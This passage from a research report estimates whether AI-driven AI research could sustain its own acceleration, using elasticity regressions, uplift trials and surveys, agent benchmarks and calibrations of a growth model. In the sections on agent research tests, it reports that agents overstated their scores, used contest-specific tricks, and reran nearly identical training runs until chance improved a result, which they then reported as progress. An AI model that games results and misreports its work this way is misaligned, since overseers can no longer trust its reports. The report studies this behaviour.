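| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but adjusting compute prices lowers the estimated elasticity for raw compute from above one to 0.89. The adjustment assumes that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, with efficiency doubling every eight months. The effective price of compute then fell further than the rental price, so the same rise in compute per employee implies a lower elasticity. The estimate of 0.89 is within one standard error of one, and with equal weights it would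 put the ceiling above 300 times the starting level. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of one.

Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is correct. They point out that if the first were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. It did change, which is evidence against the first version but doesn't establish the second. If both are wrong, adding training compute could make the bias worse.

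### Problems with the data and the market

Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute is always a third of training compute, which is the weakest part of their data. They based this on a report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "compute to train models" and $1 billion on "research compute amortization", but Epoch AI finds it unclear what these categories mean. If final training runs took only about a tenth of R&D compute that year, as Epoch AI estimated, research compute was nine times training compute, or 27 times what Whitfill and Wu assumed. One commenter on an early version calculated from their data that OpenAI's research compute would be about $30 million, when the company was known to have spent at least $1 billion.

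An error of the same proportion every year would not affect the slope, but one that grew or shrank as compute became cheaper would bias it. Laboratories may well have changed how they divide compute between research and training over a decade, which could cause such an error.

The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the regression controls for training compute, prices can explain only differences in headcount. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation, but much of that fit comes from having training compute on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

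The method also requires the prices that laboratories actually paid. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024, so rental rates are the right kind of price for it, but a large customer can negotiate a discount. A constant percentage discount would not affect the estimate of σ. If discounts grew with orders, however, the true price fell faster than the recorded one and the estimate is too high. For example, if the recorded relative price of compute halves while compute per employee rises sixfold, the estimated σ is 2.6. If the relative price the laboratory paid fell to a quarter of its initial level, the true σ is 1.3.

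Laboratories may also have been unable to buy the mix they wanted, because chips were sometimes scarce and hiring takes time. Another commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If those guesses are right, Anthropic should spend about 2.4 times as much on researchers as on research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so if the guesses held there too, its ratio of salaries to compute would be too low by a factor of about 3.5. The guesses may be wrong, but a gap that large would mean that one cannot infer how useful each input is from how much a company spends on it.

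Finally, laboratories bought more compute partly because they came to believe that larger models would perform better. They would have bought some of it even if prices had stayed the same, but the first version attributes those purchases to cheaper chips. Researchers can't separate the two causes using data from only four companies, all of which increased their compute. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment that randomly varies how much labour and compute research teams get.

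### Arguments that do not depend on the regression

Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This reply works for any value of σ if the compute needed for experiments and for AI researchers falls at the same rate. The rates may differ, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers depend on the efficiency of running them. If σ is low, whichever improves more slowly limits the rate of progress.

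Even if experiments have to keep up with frontier models, a laboratory could benefit for a while by no longer enlarging its best model and instead using each efficiency gain to run more experiments at the same level of capability.

Forethought objects that algorithmic progress did not slow down during a decade when training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, which left the world able to run far fewer near-frontier experiments. This is good evidence against a strict need for near-frontier experiments. However, total compute was growing rapidly, so researchers could run many more experiments at smaller scales, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips.

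Historical growth is also evidence against a very low σ for raw compute. Over about 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by perhaps three or four. If the two could barely replace each other, additional chips would by now be almost worthless with so few researchers per chip, yet laboratories keep buying them. This evidence is weaker against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

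Better judgement could also get more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal* on eight AI research problems, allowing each attempt up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. A model or human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). If this held in frontier research, it would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as much experiment compute, and would raise even a hard limit that compute sets on research progress by that factor.

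They also tested whether a model needs fewer experiments if it thinks for longer. Opus 5.0 became more compute-efficient as it generated more tokens. In the most demanding setting, it had to keep working while experiments ran, and it often predicted results and decided when it would stop a run. Its estimated compute efficiency was 1.38 times that of its normal maximum setting, at 53% higher total cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. A model that could predict results accurately could skip some experiments. When models predicted the results of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, the best ones closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows.

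These problems are unusually favourable to judgement because they come with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also measured efficiency by time on one chip. Reaching a result in half the time on the same hardware differs from reaching it with half the hardware, because more time gives a researcher more chances to learn from one experiment before designing the next.

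An experiment on one chip cannot show whether a method will work at the frontier. Some advantages, like the transformer's, appear fully only at large scale, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed because it is unclear how far small experiments can substitute for large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a laboratory that can learn from experiments a thousand times smaller than a frontier run can do a thousand times as many useful experiments, but the bottleneck remains. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of a frontier run.

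## Measuring how much AI speeds up human researchers

The condition r × u × v > 1 also depends on u, the effect of better models on research effort. If capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI, u is roughly the fraction by which a laboratory's total research effort rises when its models gain one ECI point and its staff and chips stay the same. If r is one and v is 6.5, progress sustains its own acceleration only if u exceeds about 0.15.

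Most of the evidence concerns uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of the people who use it. Uplift compares today's AI with no AI, but u depends on how much uplift changes from one model to the next. If uplift is 2.0 with one model and 2.1 with a model that scores a point higher, output per person rises by 5% per point. If uplift had stayed at 2.0 for the last 20 points, people would still produce twice as much as without AI, but the extra capability would have added nothing. Cunningham and colleagues add that research effort should rise by less than uplift does, because people's work is only one of the inputs to research effort.

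### Randomised trials

METR (2026) has run two trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are now long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

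The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and says they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

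Comparing two models avoids some of these problems because nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

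This pilot is close to the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, since it measures the benefit of extra capability. Dividing ln 1.8 (0.59) by the difference between the two models' ECI scores would give the gain per point, which would be about 6% if the models were ten points apart and 4% if they were 15 apart. But the pilot covers only one task, and its results are unusually quick to check, which favours AI. The pilot also measures the saving in human time, not in total research effort.

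### What technical workers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and easier to run inside AI companies. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. One value question asked how long respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median for speed was 3.

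The gap arises partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. A measure based on time saved would put the academic's speedup at 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if the website contributes almost nothing to the research.

Respondents' median estimate of their value uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, a rise of 0.43 log points. If the best models gained 15 ECI points over that year, output per person rose by about 3% per point. Some of that rise probably came from better software around the models and from practice using them, so the effect of capability alone would be smaller.

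There are several reasons to think these answers are too high. Respondents had to imagine a month without AI, and in METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

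The best-known estimate from inside an AI laboratory is higher still. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with the model as without any AI. In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The company later wrote that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

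In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations. The surveys in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. The Mythos poll was much larger, but a larger sample does not help if most respondents misjudge their uplift in the same direction.

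### What the volume of code implies

Records of work, such as the amount of code merged, don't rely on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". OpenAI also tracks the code its researchers produce and reported in September that they were contributing code faster. It considers such figures easy to gather but hard to interpret, because tasks that AI can't do take up more of researchers' effort as automation advances.

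In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. If output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power 0.5, then eight times the code means 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the output. The result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, as long as researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

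| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When AI speeds up coding and code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time from coding to other tasks. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make coding far more than eight times as fast. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

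The original share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose 50% as roughly the median of what people thought reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 with a share of 30% and 4.3 with a share of 70%.

A line of new code may also be worth less than a line of old code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code would shrink to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate of uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. But more verbose code can't easily explain the whole trend, because code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it.

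Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gives more weight to the caveats. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, useful code increases only around 2.5-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

Estimates of the time that agents save have a similar weakness. METR (2026) analysed records of agent sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that the assisted tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on uplift. This is because engineers would have built less, or built something different, without AI, as Epoch AI explains in its analysis of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

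### From faster people to faster progress

In the Mythos system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through employee productivity would take about ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was fourfold, the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but it wrote that the gains so far were mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement, which may partly explain why the required uplift is so large.

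The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputed the estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which defines uplift as how many times faster all employees would have to work, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now. A fourfold speed-up in this sense is worth more than having four times as many employees, and is much harder to achieve than a fourfold speed-up on the tasks people now choose to do with AI. Redwood Research's best guess for Anthropic was only about 1.55.

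The calculation first multiplies labour raised to the power 0.55 by experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. If people work four times as fast and compute stays the same, algorithmic research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. The calculation then assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. Overall progress therefore speeds up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

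For overall progress to double, algorithmic research has to go 2.5 times as fast. The labour speed-up this requires is 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3, but it depends heavily on the exponent for labour:

| Exponent for labour | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 0.33 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 39 |

Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Anthropic's figure would correspond to about 0.25, just below that range, and the weight of 0.33 that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's spending is near the bottom of it. A fixed exponent also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same starting weights, faster labour could speed up algorithmic research by at most a factor of 2.2, which would not be enough to double overall progress.

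The two sides may also mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research accepts that if survey answers mostly reflect general impressions, they might have to reach 40 before overall progress doubles. Kwa uses the same exponents but defines progress to exclude the contribution of larger training runs, which lowers the uplift required for a doubling from 5.3 to 3.5.

By November 2026, Anthropic had written in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Unless uplift rose about tenfold in seven months, either the April estimate was too demanding or much of the gain came from something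 other than more productive employees, such as agents doing research on their own.

Estimating u requires only the first step of Redwood Research's calculation, because the model accounts for training compute separately. The survey answers might suggest that output per person rises by 3% per ECI point. If so, applying an exponent of 0.55 gives about 1.6% more research effort per point.

### Inferring the effect from spending

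Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate u, which does not require anyone to imagine working without AI. It uses their formula for AI labour, K × C^γ, where K is inference compute and γ (gamma) measures how far better models can substitute for more of it. They derive a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 Epoch AI report by Villalobos and Atkinson on the trade-off between training and inference compute. At those values, a model that scores one ECI point higher does as much work as the old model would with about 16% to 35% more inference compute.

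How much this adds to total research effort depends on the weight of AI labour, for which Cunningham and colleagues again use inference's share of research spending, S_K. The result is u = γ × S_K:

| Inference's share of research spending | u if γ is 0.15 | u if γ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.15 |

With these values of γ, u cannot exceed 0.15 unless inference takes more than half of research spending. But γ and inference's share of spending are both poorly known. Laboratories have not published the share, and the range for γ combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, all from before coding agents came into wide use.

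A constant γ also assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can always match a stronger one. On a problem that the weaker model can't solve in any number of attempts, extra copies don't help, and γ understates the value of the better model. S_K may also be too low a weight while agent use is growing fast, because researchers may not yet have found all the work for which agents are worth their cost. Laboratories could report S_K from their own accounts, but a better estimate of γ would require experiments comparing many runs of a weaker model with fewer runs of a stronger one on real research tasks.

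## Measuring what AI systems contribute to research on their own

An agent can also search for improvements by itself for days, and what it finds adds to algorithmic progress without making any researcher faster. A laboratory could count agents as extra staff if they kept finding improvements at a steady rate, but they may find the easy ones quickly and then stall.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot picking apples in an orchard, where each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm. The robot is cheap and quick but reaches only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree.

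Let h be the share of improvements within the agent's reach, and let x_H and x_A be the spending on people and on agents. The rates f_H and f_A describe how quickly each kind of spending turns up improvements that nobody has made yet. The share of improvements still to be found is

remaining = h × e^(−f_H x_H − f_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−f_H x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that both the agent and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the improvements and searches ten times as fast per dollar as people (f_A = 10 and f_H = 1, with spending in millions of dollars).

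| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $200,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $500,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $1 million | 30% | 63% |

People overtake the agents at about $340,000. After that, further runs of the same agent find almost nothing new, because it has already found nearly everything it can.

A laboratory should switch from agents to people earlier than this, when another dollar adds the same amount either way. That happens when spending on agents reaches

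(1/f_A) × ln[h(f_A − f_H) / ((1 − h)f_H)]

as long as agents are the better buy at the start (h × f_A > f_H). In the example, the laboratory should spend about $135,000 on agents, which finds as much as $251,000 spent on people. Even unlimited spending on this agent would never be worth more than $357,000 of human work.

Once people take over again, each dollar uses up the same fraction of the remaining improvements as before. A new model therefore brings a single jump in progress, whereas in Jones's equation a lasting increase in research effort keeps adding improvements. The growth-spurt model also has an early burst that fades, but in that model AI helps with only some algorithms, while here a single algorithm has both easy and hard improvements.

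Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look fairly smooth, because new models appear often, human discoveries open up new easy improvements, and AI also helps people with their own research. A smooth record is therefore not evidence against the model.

The jumps could become self-sustaining if the improvements that agents find give the next model a longer reach. Suppose that one more percentage point of reach exposes enough improvements to raise the next model's reach by 0.8 points. The following gains are 0.64 and 0.51 points, and the whole series adds up to only five points. If the next model gained 1.2 points instead, the gains would grow until the tree thinned out. In general, the condition is

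b × d > 1

where d is the density of improvements just above the agent's present reach, and b is how much reach the next model gains from each improvement.

To estimate h, f_A and f_H, researchers would need to know what human work achieves per dollar on the same problem, and to run an agent long enough to see how fast it progresses at first and where its progress levels off. The starting algorithm should be one that only people have optimised, because otherwise a low plateau may only mean that earlier agents had already found the easy improvements. To estimate b and d, researchers would need to run several generations of models from the same starting algorithm and measure how much each improvement adds to the next model's reach.

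Cunningham and Shetty estimate none of these parameters and call the self-improving version of their model a proof of concept. From a loose reading of the evidence, they say in one passage that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a well-optimised algorithm, and in another that they could add about a month. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. To add their model to a growth model, an economist would have to track improvements within the agents' reach separately from those beyond it, because a single stock A does not distinguish them.

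### What an agent's budget buys

METR (2026) measured human and agent spending on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and April 2026. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same speed-up. The agent achieves a larger speed-up than people on budgets below the horizon and a smaller one on budgets above it.

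To estimate human effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR used a language model to estimate the effort behind the other records from their code and discussions, then multiplied those estimates by 1.58 to match the interviews. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

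To test AI agents, METR started six models from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR then retested the agents' solutions because the agents' own scores overstated their progress. The retests showed no real improvement from GPT-5 or Opus 4.1. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, but the contest's maintainer judged only about 60% of that gain acceptable. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the contest's exact accuracy target.

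The largest horizon is little more than 1% of the $250,000 or so of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the contest. The horizons are also very sensitive to the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR included chip time in the agents' spending but counted only labour for the humans. Chip time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. Leaving out the humans' computing costs probably matters little, since the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR thinks its agents used chips wastefully, but that cheaper runs would not change the horizons dramatically because the agents' progress had slowed so much. The starting record already included some improvements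 by AI, which would shorten the horizons.

GPT-5 levelled off near zero on this problem, so it apparently would not have matched Opus 4.8 even with more spending. This is evidence against treating γ, the exponent on capability in the formula for AI labour, as constant.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study does not cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In autonomous research runs by the AI company Prime Intellect, newer models differed greatly in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results. But none produced a fundamentally new method, even when they could not copy from the internet.

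The agents' spending curves come closest of these measurements to what a growth model needs, because they relate research spending to algorithmic efficiency. The horizon summarises such a curve for one problem and one starting point, and it is defined only while agents run out of improvements faster than people do. If that changes, METR suggests instead measuring the elasticity of efficiency to spending on agents, which a growth model could use directly.

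METR also calculated β from the human record. The cost of a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near zero. Taken literally, this means that ideas were not getting harder to find and that the return to research, λ/β, would be enormous. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, although most of those records used known techniques that other people had already paid to develop.

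### Research without a ready-made target

An agent in the speedrun can test an idea in minutes and has a precisely defined goal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method. The agents had to match the gain from a recent method invented by humans, which they had never seen. That human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), trains a model on written feedback, such as error messages, instead of only on a score for each attempt.

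GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain but slowed training. At equal training time, it achieved only 15%, and Sol seems to have based it on older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then reported the results as progress.

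A lack of ideas was only part of the agents' problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released later, had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither fully matched its result. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did not give agents a score to improve. They gave them the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for chips. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

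Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

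The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers' poor quality unambiguous. Three research questions are too few to estimate a success rate for research in general. Neither test measures how much research a laboratory gains per dollar, so the results describe what agents can do but cannot be used as a variable in a growth model. Regular tests of this kind could still show when it becomes realistic to assume that AI systems do all the research.

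### Company records and the choice of tasks

Laboratories have far more data, from the work their staff hand to agents every day. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human intervention, grouped by how long each would take a person. EconoTimes gives the results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

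Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed. Suppose an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate is 23% if routine tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate, and 46% if they make up 72%. Researchers who learned what the agent was good at could therefore have doubled its success rate without any improvement in the agent.

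The success rate can also understate improvement. If a new agent completes 80% of routine tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, researchers may start giving it much harder work. If routine tasks then fell to 5% of the total, the overall success rate would be back at 23%, even though the agent had improved on both kinds of task.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving every new model the same set of past tasks, or by sending agents a random sample of all research tasks, including those people would normally do themselves. Without one of these tests, the success rates only describe how a laboratory uses its agents. Even a corrected rate would not measure how much research the agents add, because that also depends on the value of the tasks and the time people spend checking results and repairing failures.

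The rates are weak evidence of who has the ideas. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report complained about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that agents' contributions may have moved beyond engineering since the tests on Opus 4.8, though Codex was working with people.

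In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much of its AI R&D is performed by AI. It tries to cover all of this work, including work that nobody delegates, by sorting it into task categories and weighting each by the staff time it takes. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, which is a reason to have outsiders check them. Epoch AI has made a similar list of more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, but it relied on the literature and its own judgement rather than company records.

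Weighting tasks by time reduces the selection problem, because giving agents more of the easy tasks does not change those tasks' share of the total. But the weights must stay fixed. If Anthropic updated them to match current working hours, tasks that Claude had taken over would count for less and less because people no longer spent time on them.

With fixed weights, the share could enter a growth model that treats research as a set of tasks. Suppose that 26% of the work, measured by the time it would take without AI, needed no human time, and that research required every task in fixed proportions. People could then spend all their time on the other 74%, and research output would rise by a factor of at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Time spent supervising the AI would reduce this gain. The gain could be larger if extra work on the automated tasks could replace some of the remaining work. The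 model would therefore also need an elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the catalogue does not provide.

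## Two calibrations of the whole loop from 2026

Two papers from 2026 assign values to every part of the loop. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration. In October, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, found that the feedback was close to the threshold for doing so if past trends were used. Both papers took most of their numbers from other studies, and both results depend heavily on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress.

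### The threshold for one ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues use the condition r × u × v > 1. They calculate r, the return to research, by dividing the log of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency by the log of annual growth in research effort. They take both to triple each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For effort, they assume that staff and experiment compute each triple annually. They leave out the recent surge in inference compute because its share of spending is unknown and probably still low. Their figure for algorithmic progress also comes from a 2024 study, which predates the surge.

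They use 6.5 ECI points per log point for v, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. The condition is then 1 × u × 6.5 > 1, or u > 0.154. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if a model that scores one point higher raised a laboratory's research effort by more than about 15%.

They have almost no direct evidence for u, so they compare this threshold with a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from the time of the earlier release did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, so the calculation starts from no uplift and ends with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. Spread over 16 points, this gives u = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product r × u × v is then 0.56, a little over half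 of what the condition requires.

Even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their uplift and their labour is only one input to research. Using Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 on labour lowers u to 0.048 and the product to 0.31.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If uplift stayed at one for the first eight points and then quadrupled over the last eight, u would now be 0.17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that u is increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them add that they don't find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck.

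Errors in the index matter less. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 141.8 and Opus 4.8 a score of 157.7, with 90% intervals of roughly two points on either side. Even if the two scores were at opposite ends of their intervals, they would differ by 12.5 to 20.1 points, and u would be between 0.07 and 0.11. The fourfold figure, however, refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If that model scored 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, u would be 0.07.

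Comparing two neighbouring models is much less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the threshold with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which they put one point apart. Under their condition, Anthropic's progress would have become self-sustaining if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. The two models are 1.8 points apart in Epoch AI's scores, which would raise the required gain to 32%. The intervals for the two scores also overlap, so the models may be equally capable.

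Points on the index may also differ in how much they help research. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026, at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, at 167 to Astra's 164, so a laboratory that switched from Fable 5.1 to Astra might write worse code despite the higher overall score.

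### What a faster rate of algorithmic progress would change

Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, but they do not use it in their calibration. If it replaced the threefold figure and everything else stayed the same, r would be ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.10. The threshold for u would fall to 1 / (2.10 × 6.5) = 0.073. The rough figure of 0.087 would then be above the threshold, and the same evidence would suggest that progress was already self-sustaining. (This calculation and those in the table below do not appear in the paper. They apply its formula to other published figures.)

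However, tenfold algorithmic progress a year is hard to reconcile with a v of 6.5. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If each log point of effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points, that rise requires 2.15 log points a year. Tenfold algorithmic progress alone would supply 2.30, leaving no room for growth in training compute, which has historically grown four- to fivefold a year.

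If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, effective compute grows by 2.30 + 1.50 = 3.81 log points a year. The 14 points then imply a v of only 3.7. The lower v offsets much of the increase in r, and the threshold for u is 0.13, again above the rough figure.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Annual growth in training compute | v | r | Threshold for u | r × u × v if u is 0.087 |
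|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (original calibration) | not used | 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.154 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | not used | 6.5 | 2.10 | 0.073 | 1.18 |
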